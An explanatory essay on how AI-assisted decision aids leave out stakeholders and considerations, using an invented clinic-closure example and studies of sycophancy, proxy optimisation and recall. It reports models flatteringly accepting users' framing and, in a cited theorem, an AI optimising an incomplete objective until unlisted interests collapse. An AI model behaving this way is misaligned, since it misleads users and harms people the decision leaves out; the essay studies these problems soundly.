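# Detecting omitted stakeholders and considerations in AI-assisted decision support

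## How a decision aid comes to leave people and reasons out

A decision-support system is software that helps a person compare options and make a decision, but doesn't make it for them. The simplest kind is a scoring sheet, where the user rates each option against a few criteria and the sheet adds up the ratings. A chat assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to reply in ordinary language) is also a decision-support system when people describe a situation to it and ask what to do. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) borrows a phrase from older research to describe the aim of such systems, which is "to guide and direct the decision-maker towards a better solution".

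People bring many such questions to chat assistants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, asked what the user should do in their own life, and about a quarter of those concerned work or careers. A manager's question about her organisation would probably fall outside that count, so the total for decisions of every kind must be higher.

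A decision aid starts from what its user enters, and the user may leave out someone the decision will hurt or a reason that would have changed it.

### The Saturday clinic

In an invented example, a clinic manager asks an assistant whether she should close on Saturdays and extend weekday hours instead. She mentions the doctors, receptionists and patients, and her objectives are cost, the staff rota and waiting time. She does not mention patients who cannot come on weekdays, their carers, or the nearby emergency department, where some of those patients may go if the clinic is closed on Saturdays.

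The gap is harder to see because she did name the patients. Longer weekday hours may well shorten the wait for everyone who can come on a weekday. But patients who stop coming have no waiting time, so they are not counted in her only objective about patients. A recommendation to close could follow sensibly from everything she wrote and still be a bad one.

### Who counts and what counts

A stakeholder is a person, group or other party whose interests a decision affects. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Freeman introduced the idea in management theory in 1984 to describe what a firm owes and to whom. His narrow definition covers those without whose support the organisation would not exist. His wide definition covers anyone who can affect the organisation's purpose or is affected by it. The clinic's doctors are stakeholders under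 both definitions, but the emergency department is a stakeholder only under the wide one.

Software designers later split the wide group in two. Value-sensitive design, a method that starts a project from the values of the people it affects, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who do not but still feel its effects. In decision support, the decision affects people much more than the software does, so an indirect stakeholder is someone who is affected by the result but neither makes the decision nor uses the system. Indirect stakeholders are easier to forget, but they are not always forgotten. In the clinic, the manager is the only direct stakeholder. The receptionists and the emergency department are both indirect, and she remembered one but forgot the other.

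*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) uses a broader formal definition that also includes anyone who perceives themselves to be affected. In its example of a medical service, the direct stakeholders include elderly people who would benefit but have no internet access, and members of foreign minorities who do not speak the national language and have no insurance. The indirect stakeholders include young doctors who have not yet built enough of a reputation to earn a good rating. A list of only "patients" and "doctors" would look complete but omit all of these groups, much as the clinic manager's list does.

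It is unclear how far such a list should go. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that helps physicians write clinical notes, whose stakeholders also include patients, families or caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators. They concede that naming every indirect stakeholder can look intractable. They offer no formula for choosing among them, but suggest asking who has little voice in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in unintended ways. Ajmani and colleagues point out that, in theory, every human being is an indirect stakeholder of almost anything. Practitioners therefore fell back on "key" stakeholders, whom the technology significantly implicates, and the researcher decides who these are.

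Ajmani and colleagues also argue that the definition includes the wrong people. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the tool predicts too much reoffending, so he is affected by the tool and counts as a stakeholder. If designers should also value every stakeholder's perspective, they must value his, and most people would balk at that. But the problem comes mostly from this added premise. A decision-maker can record that a decision affects somebody without giving him a say in it, and one who writes down the prison owner's profit motive is better placed to guard against it than one who never thought of him.

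A consideration is any reason, interest, risk or objective that bears on which option is better. An omission is a stakeholder or consideration that bears on the decision but that the system does not weigh. If the manager had included the emergency department but given it very little weight, one could disagree with her, but that would not be an omission. An omission also doesn't always change which option is better. If almost every Saturday patient could just as well come on a Tuesday evening, closing would still be the better option, though the manager would have been right by luck.

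### From the description to the recommendation

People and reasons can drop out at each of several steps between the manager's situation and the assistant's advice. Eigner and Händler use Simon's three phases of decision-making. In the intelligence phase, the decision-maker recognises a problem and gathers information. In the design phase, she structures the problem, sets criteria and lists alternatives. In the choice phase, she picks the alternative that best fits the criteria. With a decision aid, the user does at least part of the intelligence phase before she types anything, then describes the result to the system. The system organises that description, weighs what it has organised, and returns a recommendation.

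The user makes the earliest omissions, before the assistant receives the request. The manager may not think of people who work from Monday to Friday, because she sees the rota every day but never meets the patients who would stay away. She may think of them but not enter them, because the form has no field for them or because she assumes an assistant would know. Or she may deliberately exclude them because she would rather they did not count. All three produce the same message, so the assistant cannot tell from the words alone which of them happened. The difference matters for any remedy. A forgetful manager may need only a question such as "does anyone depend on the Saturday opening?", while a manager who has already decided can answer "no".

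The system can also lose what the user did enter. Suppose the manager pastes in a thousand comments from a patient survey and asks for a summary first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested a similar task, using 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI changes life. Contributors said whether they regarded their own view as a minority one, and language models then summarised the opinions. In every model tested, the summaries represented the self-declared minority less well than everyone else. The study covered only two questions, and people can misjudge how common their view is. Still, a summary has to leave something out, and a handful of remarks about Saturdays could easily be dropped from a thousand comments that are mostly about parking.

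The weighing procedure itself can leave people and reasons out. Multi-criteria decision analysis is the formal version of the scoring sheet. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) tells British civil servants to begin by identifying stakeholders with a broad range of perspectives. Some of these stakeholders are then appointed as "decision stakeholders", and only their preferences formally enter the model. The others give advice and help the group understand the problem. They can influence the result through the decision stakeholders, but if they fail to, the score won't reflect what they wanted, as could happen to a carer who attends the clinic's workshop.

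### Systems that only process entries

The arithmetic of a scoring sheet is short enough to show why it cannot notice a gap. The standard model in the guide is a weighted sum:

$$V = v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + v_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $V$ is the overall value of an option. Each $v$ measures how strongly the decision stakeholders prefer the option's performance on one criterion, typically on a scale from 0 to 100, and each $w$ is that criterion's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A criterion that nobody entered has no term in the sum, and the weights of the others still add up to 1, so the total is on the same 0-to-100 scale whether the sheet holds every relevant criterion or half of them. The guide warns that the method "rarely captures all the nuances" of a decision. It relies on people as safeguards, through workshops, an experienced facilitator and an independent reviewer.

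Argument maps have a similar limit. They are diagrams that link a claim to the reasons for and against it, and those reasons to further reasons. Software can flag a reason that isn't linked to any claim, but a reason nobody gave won't appear on the map.

A fixed list of factors improves on this somewhat. *Rethinking Build vs. Buy Decisions in Enterprise Software* (Misra, Kaulgud and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the consultancy Accenture for companies deciding whether to write a piece of software or buy it. Users answer a question about each factor under four headings: strategy, the characteristics of the application, cost and budget, and risk. They may skip any question they cannot answer. The tool evaluates only the factors they specify and treats the others as neutral, but it shows where information is missing.

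Treating a skipped factor as "neutral" can still do harm, because if the factor in fact favours buying, setting it aside tilts the comparison towards building. The list also catches only what its makers foresaw. Misra and colleagues applied the tool to a cross-border payments system for a central monetary authority, using values that the customer's own stakeholders supplied, and none of the four headings covers the people who would send or receive the payments. This is a single case reported by the tool's own makers. It shows how the mechanism works but is little evidence of how often it catches an omission that matters.

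### What a language model can add

A language model differs in an important way, since it can bring in material the user never supplied. Eigner and Händler found a possible use for one in each of Simon's phases. A model could ask questions that lead the user to other sides of the problem, propose criteria from industry standards or expert opinion, suggest alternatives, and play through scenarios. They assessed this potential in early 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading example. Today's models are far more capable, but the main point of the assessment still largely holds. An assistant can reply to the clinic manager by asking who comes on Saturdays and why.

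The points a model adds from its training tend to be general and to favour some groups' perspectives over others. The best evidence comes from American rulemaking, in which federal agencies publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and then issue a final version. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, asked language models how a given proposal should change, and compared their answers with what people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched a human comment. The models criticised proposals broadly but in general terms, without the citations and arguments from lived experience that people supplied. Most models agreed most with the government's perspective, overlapping with up to 68% of its claims, and least with that of labour unions, with overlap as low as 26%. Instructing a model to speak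 as a particular kind of commenter did not remove the skew.

The 18–30% figure measures resemblance to the public's comments. It doesn't show how much of the remainder was worthless, because a point that no commenter raised may still be good. A language model also judged which claims matched, though it agreed well with human judgement in a blind check of 52 pairs. The lack of lived experience is the more worrying result for cases like the clinic. A model may well produce "consider accessibility for vulnerable patients", but that lacks the detail of a carer's explanation of why Saturday is the only day she can bring her father in.

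Such details do change decisions. Spangher and colleagues found that final rules directly used wording from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions the agency had modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions it had newly added.

### The user's description as the frame

A model that is able to add something may not do so unasked, since it usually answers the question it gets on the user's terms. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 3,027 personal advice queries with eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one query, a longboarder asked how to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A human adviser answered that the fear was healthy, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless. On average, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% of human replies.

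Those models are now outdated, and the human figure deserves as much attention as theirs, because people also mostly answer the question as it is asked. An assistant can also accept a question's framing without missing a stakeholder. It could accept that the manager wants to reorganise her opening hours and still ask about the Saturday patients. But if she asks how best to announce the closure, her question assumes that the decision has been made, and a reply that accepts this assumption will leave those patients out.

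There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash and followed each reply with a question such as "Are you sure?". Both models accepted the user's premises more often in the second reply than in the first. This result is weak evidence because the study capped replies at 100 tokens, well under a hundred words, which leaves little room to question anything. For second replies, the automated framing scores also differed from human scores by as much as 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

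Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview are better than their predecessors at seeing past a user's initial framing, though this is the company's own qualitative judgement. In its example, a user asks whether their text messages are clingy, and Opus 4.7 points to anxious thoughts the user described earlier in the conversation. The clinic manager's assistant would instead have to think of people who appear nowhere in the conversation, which is harder and needs a different test.

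Theoretical analysis can show how leaving out a party or reason changes a ranking of options. Experiments on people, language models, advice and prompts measure how often such omissions occur and what corrects them. Trials of tools with users and studies of organisations show what happens when somebody presents the missing perspective to a person who has to act on it.

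## What theory says about omissions and the checks for them

Leaving a criterion out of a scoring sheet is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Zero is the wrong weight for a criterion that matters, but it doesn't always produce the wrong recommendation. The clinic example has few enough numbers to show when it does.

### When an omission changes the ranking

Decision analysts call the weighted sum the additive value model and write it as

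$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i v_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is an option and $i$ is a consideration. The scores below run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, and the weights again add up to 1. Suppose the manager cares most about cost and has become less hopeful about waiting times, because the Saturday patients who switch to weekdays might need more time than the extra hours provide.

| Consideration | Weight | Closing on Saturdays | Keeping Saturdays |
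|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Staff rota | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Waiting time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Closing wins easily. Then she remembers the patients who cannot come on weekdays and adds their access to the clinic as a fourth consideration, on which closing scores 0.1 and keeping Saturdays scores 0.9. If access has weight $w$, she has to multiply the other three weights by $1-w$ so that all four still add up to 1. The totals become

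$$V(\text{close}) = 0.79(1-w) + 0.1w = 0.79 - 0.69w$$

$$V(\text{keep}) = 0.46(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.46 + 0.44w$$

They are equal when $0.33 = 1.13w$, or $w$ is about 0.29. Above that, keeping Saturdays is the better option. At the crossover, cost has a weight of about 0.35, the rota 0.21 and waiting time 0.14. To prefer keeping Saturdays, the manager would have to think access more important than the rota but could still think it less important than cost, which is a plausible view for someone who runs a clinic.

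The same calculation works for any pair of options. If the leading option is ahead by $d$ on the listed considerations, and the missing consideration favours the other option by $g$, the ranking reverses when the missing weight exceeds

$$w^* = \frac{d}{d+g}$$

Scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so $w^*$ is never below $d/(1+d)$, which is about 0.25 for the clinic. Even before the manager knows what she forgot, she can tell that the missing considerations cannot overturn her result unless together they deserve at least about a quarter of the total weight. If closing had led by only 0.05, a missing weight of just under 5% could have been enough to overturn it. A search for omissions is therefore most useful when the options are close.

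This bound assumes that the existing scores are right and that every consideration trades off against the others, but some considerations don't. If the clinic's contract required it to open on Saturdays, closing would be ruled out whatever its total score.

An omission can also distort a score, as the missing Saturday patients do with waiting time. But correcting that score would not change the result here. Even if the manager cut closing's score for waiting time from 0.5 to 0, its total would fall only to 0.69, still well ahead of 0.46. Access could change the result only if she entered it separately.

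Missing considerations can also favour either option, so a check that stops at the first forgotten objection can turn a recommendation that was right by luck into a wrong one. Suppose access deserves a weight of 0.35, which puts keeping Saturdays ahead by 0.61 to 0.55, but the manager has also forgotten that two doctors are likely to resign over weekend work. If she gives staff retention a weight of 0.2, with scores of 0.9 for closing and 0.3 for keeping Saturdays, closing leads again by 0.62 to 0.55.

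### Optimising an incomplete objective

The manager is comparing two existing options, but the same omission can do more damage when a system searches for the best possible option. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simplified world with one human and one robot that acts on her behalf.

The human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better for her. She can name only $J$ of them, where $J$ is smaller than $L$, and the robot's objective, called a proxy, depends only on those. Resources are limited, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what is available. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it approaches the best achievable value, or without end if there is no best value.

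Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster if the floor is high. The second theorem gives the exact conditions under which the human ends up worse off than any chosen level of utility $u$. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or worse for her than $u$. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every $u$.) Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a sufficiently low floor.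 The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in advertising revenue, for example, adds less to the human's utility for the resources it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, using invented figures, that these two start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, which gives a utility of 16. The system can first use the spare resources, and utility can rise to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the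 other two are zero. Utility has then dropped to 14.1, below where it started, although the proxy rose throughout.

They examine two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. The other is to let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the robot might sacrifice a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny improvement in the proxy, so her best guarantee is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. If the robot doesn't waste resources, she can instead name the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use, let the robot make a small change, and then choose again. Each step leaves her better off, as long as the robot does not move too far before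 she can respond.

The second remedy depends on the human knowing how much every attribute matters to her, including those she leaves out of the proxy. It therefore suits a manager who knows about the Saturday patients but has only three boxes on her form. A manager who never thought of those patients could revise her three objectives every week and still leave them out, unless she sees how they are affected and recognises that she cares about it.

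These results don't prove that a person who forgets one consideration will choose badly. The manager is choosing between two timetables, and neither came from a search that sacrificed everything she didn't mention. When there are only a few options, the one that does best on the listed considerations may also do well on the missing one. The theorems describe where a long optimisation ends, but the designer can gain at first, as in the invented figures. The theorems also concern one person with one utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, so applying their result to missing stakeholders requires a further step.

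The result matters more for decision support when the system also generates the options. If the manager asks for the best of five hundred possible timetables on cost, rota and waiting time, the top-scoring one may well save money by worsening something she did not list, since that harm does not lower its score. A series of small decisions could have the same effect if she trims the hours every year and judges each cut on the same three measures.

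### The stakeholder grid

To look for omissions systematically, it helps to write down what is at stake for whom. A stakeholder grid has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each consideration. The manager's original message, before she remembered anyone else, might give this one:

| Stakeholder | Cost | Staff rota | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Saves a day's running costs | | |
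| Doctors | | No more weekend shifts | |
| Patients | | | Weekday queue changes |
| Receptionists | | | |

The receptionists are an unassigned stakeholder because the manager named them but attached no interest, value or argument to them, so their row is empty. A program can find empty rows without any information about clinics, but it cannot determine whether the gap matters. The receptionists may be glad to lose their Saturday shifts, they may depend on the weekend pay, or they may be unaffected.

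The emergency department is an unlisted stakeholder because it has no row, and nothing in the table indicates that it is missing. Someone could still find the omission by checking the table against a list of parties that changes to health services usually affect, which would probably include "neighbouring health services". It might also include carers and people with fixed working hours.

Now suppose a food bank borrows the clinic's car park every Saturday and needs someone to unlock the gate. The food bank is also an unlisted stakeholder, but no standard list for clinics would name it. The manager would learn about it from someone who goes there on Saturdays. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with services that depend on where their users are. Their indirect stakeholders emerge mainly through encounters in shared physical places,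 so designers who don't know the place may miss important groups. The paper proposes using local data to address this.

A check that reads only the manager's entries can reliably find the empty row but neither of the missing rows. Two clinic managers could type exactly the same message even if sixty patients at one clinic can come only on Saturdays and everyone at the other can come on a weekday. The check must return the same result for both because its input is the same, so whether or not it reports missing patients, it will be wrong about one clinic. It can find the receptionists' empty row because both messages contain it.

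An outside list supplies questions worth asking at both clinics, such as "does anyone depend on the Saturday opening?", but it doesn't show which clinic is which either. The two managers will give different answers, so the list works only if the person answering knows the clinic or is willing to find out. The same applies to a language model, whose training gives it something like a very long list of this kind. A prompt can tell it to look for empty rows or for missing ones, but any missing rows it suggests are still guesses that somebody has to check.

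Lists of considerations also exist. *Value Sensitive Design*, an early account of the method by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, lists 13 values that technology often affects, including privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness. They say that the list is not complete and that perhaps no such list could be complete.

An analysis that omits a stakeholder often omits a consideration too. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe an experiment in which office workers had, instead of a window, a large screen showing live video of a public plaza with a fountain. The researchers first considered how the view might benefit the workers' health, emotional well-being and creativity. They soon realised that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it, so they added privacy and consent to the considerations. They then surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 30 at length. More women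 than men were concerned about the invasion of privacy, so treating passers-by as a single group would have hidden an important difference.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Comparing two lists of stakeholders can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both, though not who they are. This method, called capture-recapture, is one ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. The share of marked fish in a second catch then indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

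Suppose two of the manager's colleagues list stakeholders separately. One names 8, the other names 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second colleague found 5 of the first colleague's 8, or five eighths. If she is equally good at finding stakeholders in general, her 10 should be about five eighths of the total:

$$N = \frac{8 \times 10}{5} = 16$$

Together they have named $8 + 10 - 5 = 13$ different parties, so about 3 are still missing.

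The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a party no more likely to be on the other. That is rarely true when people think about the same clinic, because some parties are obvious to everybody and others to hardly anyone. Suppose there are 30 stakeholders, 10 obvious and 20 obscure, and each colleague has an 80% chance of naming each obvious one and a 10% chance of naming each obscure one. On average, each list will have 10 names, 6.6 of them shared. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the true number. The colleagues will have named about 13 parties between them, so they will think 2 are missing when nearly 17 are.

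The estimate leaves out parties that neither colleague could have thought of. If there were six of those in the first example, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 16. Two lists from the same language model, or from two managers who share an office, are likely to miss the same parties. The estimate will be too high if the colleagues divide the work, with one looking at staff and the other at patients, because their lists will hardly overlap.

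Small lists also make the result fragile. If the manager decides that "carers" on one list and "relatives" on the other are the same people, the overlap grows from 5 to 6, and the estimated total drops from 16 to about 13 and the estimated number missing from 3 to about 1. Overall, when two people have worked separately from similar knowledge, the estimate is better evidence that a list is incomplete than that it is complete. It also gives only the number of missing parties, so somebody still has to identify them.

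### Who belongs in the grid

Counting missing stakeholders requires a rule for who qualifies as one. If one colleague includes the firm that cleans the clinic and the other excludes contractors, their lists will overlap less even though neither forgot anybody.

Value-sensitive design counts everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including people who don't use it or have no say in it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of computerised medical records, which designers often built around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients and their privacy. A list of the system's users would have left out the patients because they didn't operate it.

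Friedman, Kahn and Borning concede that the rule can also include nearly everyone else. The growth of AI makes this problem more pressing, and Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system faces the public. Various authors have tried to narrow the rule by rewording it. A *Glossary* of terms from value-sensitive design covers only those who "might reasonably be affected", so the argument becomes one about what is reasonable. In practice, designers do stop adding stakeholders at some point. The medical-service example in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* named 20, although that work defines stakeholders even more broadly.

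Friedman, Kahn and Borning's own rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* recommends nearly the same rule more than twenty years later. The rule would put the Saturday patients near the top of the clinic's list, but the food bank, as a small group with a moderate problem, would rank low. The manager would also need to know how strongly a party is affected before deciding whether to look into that party's situation, and often only the party itself could tell her.

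In their 2026 thought experiments, Ajmani and colleagues test the "affected by" rule by applying it to different people for the same technology, the court tool that predicts reoffending. A judge counts, as one would expect, because judges use the tool, but the prison owner counts too. They argue that the rule is also too narrow. A legislator never uses the tool and is unlikely to be meaningfully affected by it, so the rule gives designers no reason to consult her, even on a question of public policy.

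Ajmani and colleagues consider several replies to this. A bad tool might cost the legislator votes, but not if she were elected for life. She might end up as a defendant herself, but so might anyone, which would make everyone in society a stakeholder. And if a person's standing grew with the chance of being affected, a corrupt legislator would count for more than an honest one. This is also a problem for the rule of thumb, which ranks people by how strongly they are affected, regardless of the reason. To rule out all such replies, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator", legitimately elected by the people of Earth but living light years away, whom nothing on Earth can affect. Many people would say that its view should still count, and the rule cannot explain why.

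They then try a narrower rule from management theory, which counts someone as a stakeholder only if they are owed a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, because he is owed nothing beyond the basic rights everyone has. They argue that the alien legislator counts as a stakeholder again, because voters chose it to make policy. This second argument is less convincing, because an election gives the legislator authority over the tool but doesn't obviously create an obligation towards the legislator. They also propose keeping the wide rule and adding an order of priority from critical race theory, a body of work on how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality. A previously convicted person from a racial minority would then take precedence over the prison owner.

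The obligation rule would make a poor check for omissions. The clinic has a duty to its Saturday patients but probably none to the emergency department, so the rule would leave the department off the grid even though closing would burden it with extra patients. A wide rule is better for deciding who gets a row, and a narrower one for deciding whose views carry weight. The alien legislator has authority over the decision, so the decision-maker should record that its approval is needed, even if the legislator has no stake in the outcome. A wide rule takes more time to apply, and a grid with two hundred rows may be no more useful to a busy manager than one with four.

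Management theory also has a way to rank the rows. Mitchell, Agle and Wood, whose scheme Ajmani and colleagues draw on, use three attributes: power to influence the outcome, the legitimacy of a claim, and its urgency. Anyone with at least one is a stakeholder, and those with more rank higher. They call people with urgency alone "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" and say managers should not put them ahead of those with power or legitimacy.

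Mitchell, Agle and Wood meant the ranking largely as an account of whom managers do notice rather than whom they should, so it is useful for predicting omissions. The clinic's doctors have power because they can resign, legitimacy because they have contracts, and urgency because next month's rota is due. The Saturday patients have a legitimate and perhaps urgent claim but almost no power, and the manager forgot them. She could therefore use the ranking in reverse and look for people who have a good claim but no means of pressing it. She should not use it to decide whom to leave out, because that would repeat the bias it describes.

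Ulrich (2019), in *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics*, asks decision-makers to state what they treat as relevant and irrelevant, so that they and others can question it. He starts from the idea that a change is an improvement only with respect to some system, meaning the part of the world that the speaker treats as relevant. He calls the choices that define this part boundary judgments. For example, "Closing on Saturdays would improve the service" might be true of the clinic on weekdays but false of the town's health care as a whole, including the emergency department.

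Ulrich offers twelve questions for making such judgments explicit and comparing the alternatives. *Determining Boundary Judgements with CSH* sorts them into four groups, which are motives, power, knowledge and legitimacy. The first three concern the people involved, who have influence, and the fourth concerns the people affected, who have none. Each question has two forms, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. In Ulrich and Reynolds's version, the tenth question is about a "witness": who represents the interests of those whom the plan harms but does not involve, and who ought to? *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022) extends this question to those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations and non-human nature.

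At the clinic, the answer to the first half of the question is that nobody represents the patients who can only come on Saturdays. The answer to the second half might be a patients' group, or a receptionist who works that day. The difference between the two answers gives the manager something to act on, even if she never settles on a general definition of a stakeholder. But the question doesn't supply any names. If she answers it alone, she has to recall the people the plan harms from the same memory she relied on when she left them out of her message, so the question will help only if its wording brings them to mind.

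## Experiments on what people leave out

People cannot count what they have forgotten, so researchers use experiments to measure it. They can delete items from a list and see whether readers account for what is missing, or ask people to write a list from memory and then show them a longer one. Both kinds of experiment have found large omissions, and later experiments compared ways of asking that might help people remember more.

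### Causes missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) pointed out that one could draw a tree for almost any problem, from a nuclear reactor's core melting to a baby crying for more than five minutes. Their experiment used a tree for a car that fails to start.

The same three researchers describe the method in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a tree of possible causes and asked how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. One group saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another group saw a tree without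 the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both pruned trees kept the branch for all other problems, where the missing causes now belonged.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 delays in 100 to other problems and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief. When those three branches were removed, the figure for other problems should have risen to 46.8, but it only doubled, to about 16. So roughly 8 of the 39 delays moved to other problems. The other 31 or so went to the battery, fuel and engine, which seemed more important only because the alternatives were not shown. A second study had the same result, and people in it who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of every kind were less likely.

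Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years in the trade, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust completely. A mechanic who knows that ignitions fail may still not think of it while looking at a diagram about batteries.

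Availability is one of three explanations for why people underestimate what a fault tree leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Under the availability account, the missing causes don't come to mind. Under the ambiguity account, people are unsure where a cause belongs and assign it to a branch already shown. Under the credibility account, people trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, so they assume little is left over. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and, to isolate availability, separately recorded which causes people generated.

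Under the three accounts, a decision aid would need, respectively, prompts that bring causes to mind, clearer labels, or a plain statement that the list is incomplete. There is some evidence that availability is at least part of the explanation. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same error among managers in 1988, and generating further causes reduced it. The students made the error even though the original instructions included the caveat that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". This counts somewhat against the credibility account, although a student could accept the caveat and still assume the gaps were small.

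The clinic manager would face the same difficulty if she added an "everything else" row to her scoring sheet. She would have to judge whether that row deserved about a quarter of the total weight, which is enough to overturn her result, and the fault-tree results suggest she would guess too low. This is an extrapolation, because the students estimated how often cars break down, while she would be deciding how much each consideration matters.

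### Objectives people leave off their own lists

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) examined the objectives people leave out when they consider a decision they have made or are about to make. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in the decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones they considered relevant. Finally, they matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had recognised as relevant but had not listed themselves. The master list served as a reference list, which is a fuller list used to score another for completeness. The researchers drew it up themselves, with help from students or from the participants' own answers.

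In the first two studies, business students explained why they would choose a particular MBA programme, a choice they had already made. The participants in the third study were students looking for a summer internship. The table gives the average number of objectives per person.

| Decision | Participants | Ticked as relevant | Written unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
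| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues say that participants omitted "nearly half" of the relevant objectives, but the average was slightly more than half in all three studies. The internship students did no better than the others, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

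Participants later judged many of the objectives they had omitted to be important. In the first study, 71% had not written down at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. In the second study, participants ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves, and the figures rose to 79% and 35%. In the third, participants rated importance from 1 to 9, and the objectives they had only recognised averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had come up with themselves.

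If those ratings were weights in a scoring sheet, the missing objectives would carry about half the total, well over the quarter that could matter in the clinic example. Half is surely too high, though. The internship list included both "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and the first is mostly a means to the second, so including both would count the same benefit twice. The missing objectives would also have to favour a different option to change the decision, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

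They also describe a case from the 1990s, when Seagate Technology, which made disk drives, bought about a dozen software firms and needed a common set of objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first let them talk freely, then used questions such as "What are Seagate Software's objectives for its customers?" to steer them towards subjects they had barely covered. Each executive received a written summary and could add to it. Together the executives produced 39 specific objectives, but on average each had named only 14, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

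This figure isn't directly comparable with the student results. The list of 39 objectives combined everything the 12 executives had named, so each additional executive could lengthen it and lower the share that each of the others had named. The executives also reviewed the list as a group, rather than ticking items privately, and agreed that it represented what the company wanted. In a meeting, it is easier to go along with a colleague's objective than to say it doesn't matter.

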